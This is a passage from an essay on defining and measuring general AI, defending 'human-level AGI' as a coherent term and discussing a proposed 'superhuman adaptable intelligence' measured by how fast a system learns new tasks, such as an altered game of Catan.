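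They are right that people are not good at everything, but "human-level AGI" is still a coherent term. It can mean a range of abilities about as wide as ours, much as a "general" hospital treats most illnesses but not all. The theorem is also a weaker objection than it sounds, because it averages over all possible problems. Most of these have no useful pattern, whereas the problems people want to solve have a lot in common.

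Their alternative is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and could also do useful things that people can't. They would measure progress towards it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. By this standard, the Imitation Game is a poor target, because it rewards a system for reproducing human limitations. The manual test is much closer to what they want. An examiner could record how many games of an altered Catan a system needs before it plays as well as the people at the table, and this number would be useful whether or not those people count as generally intelligent.
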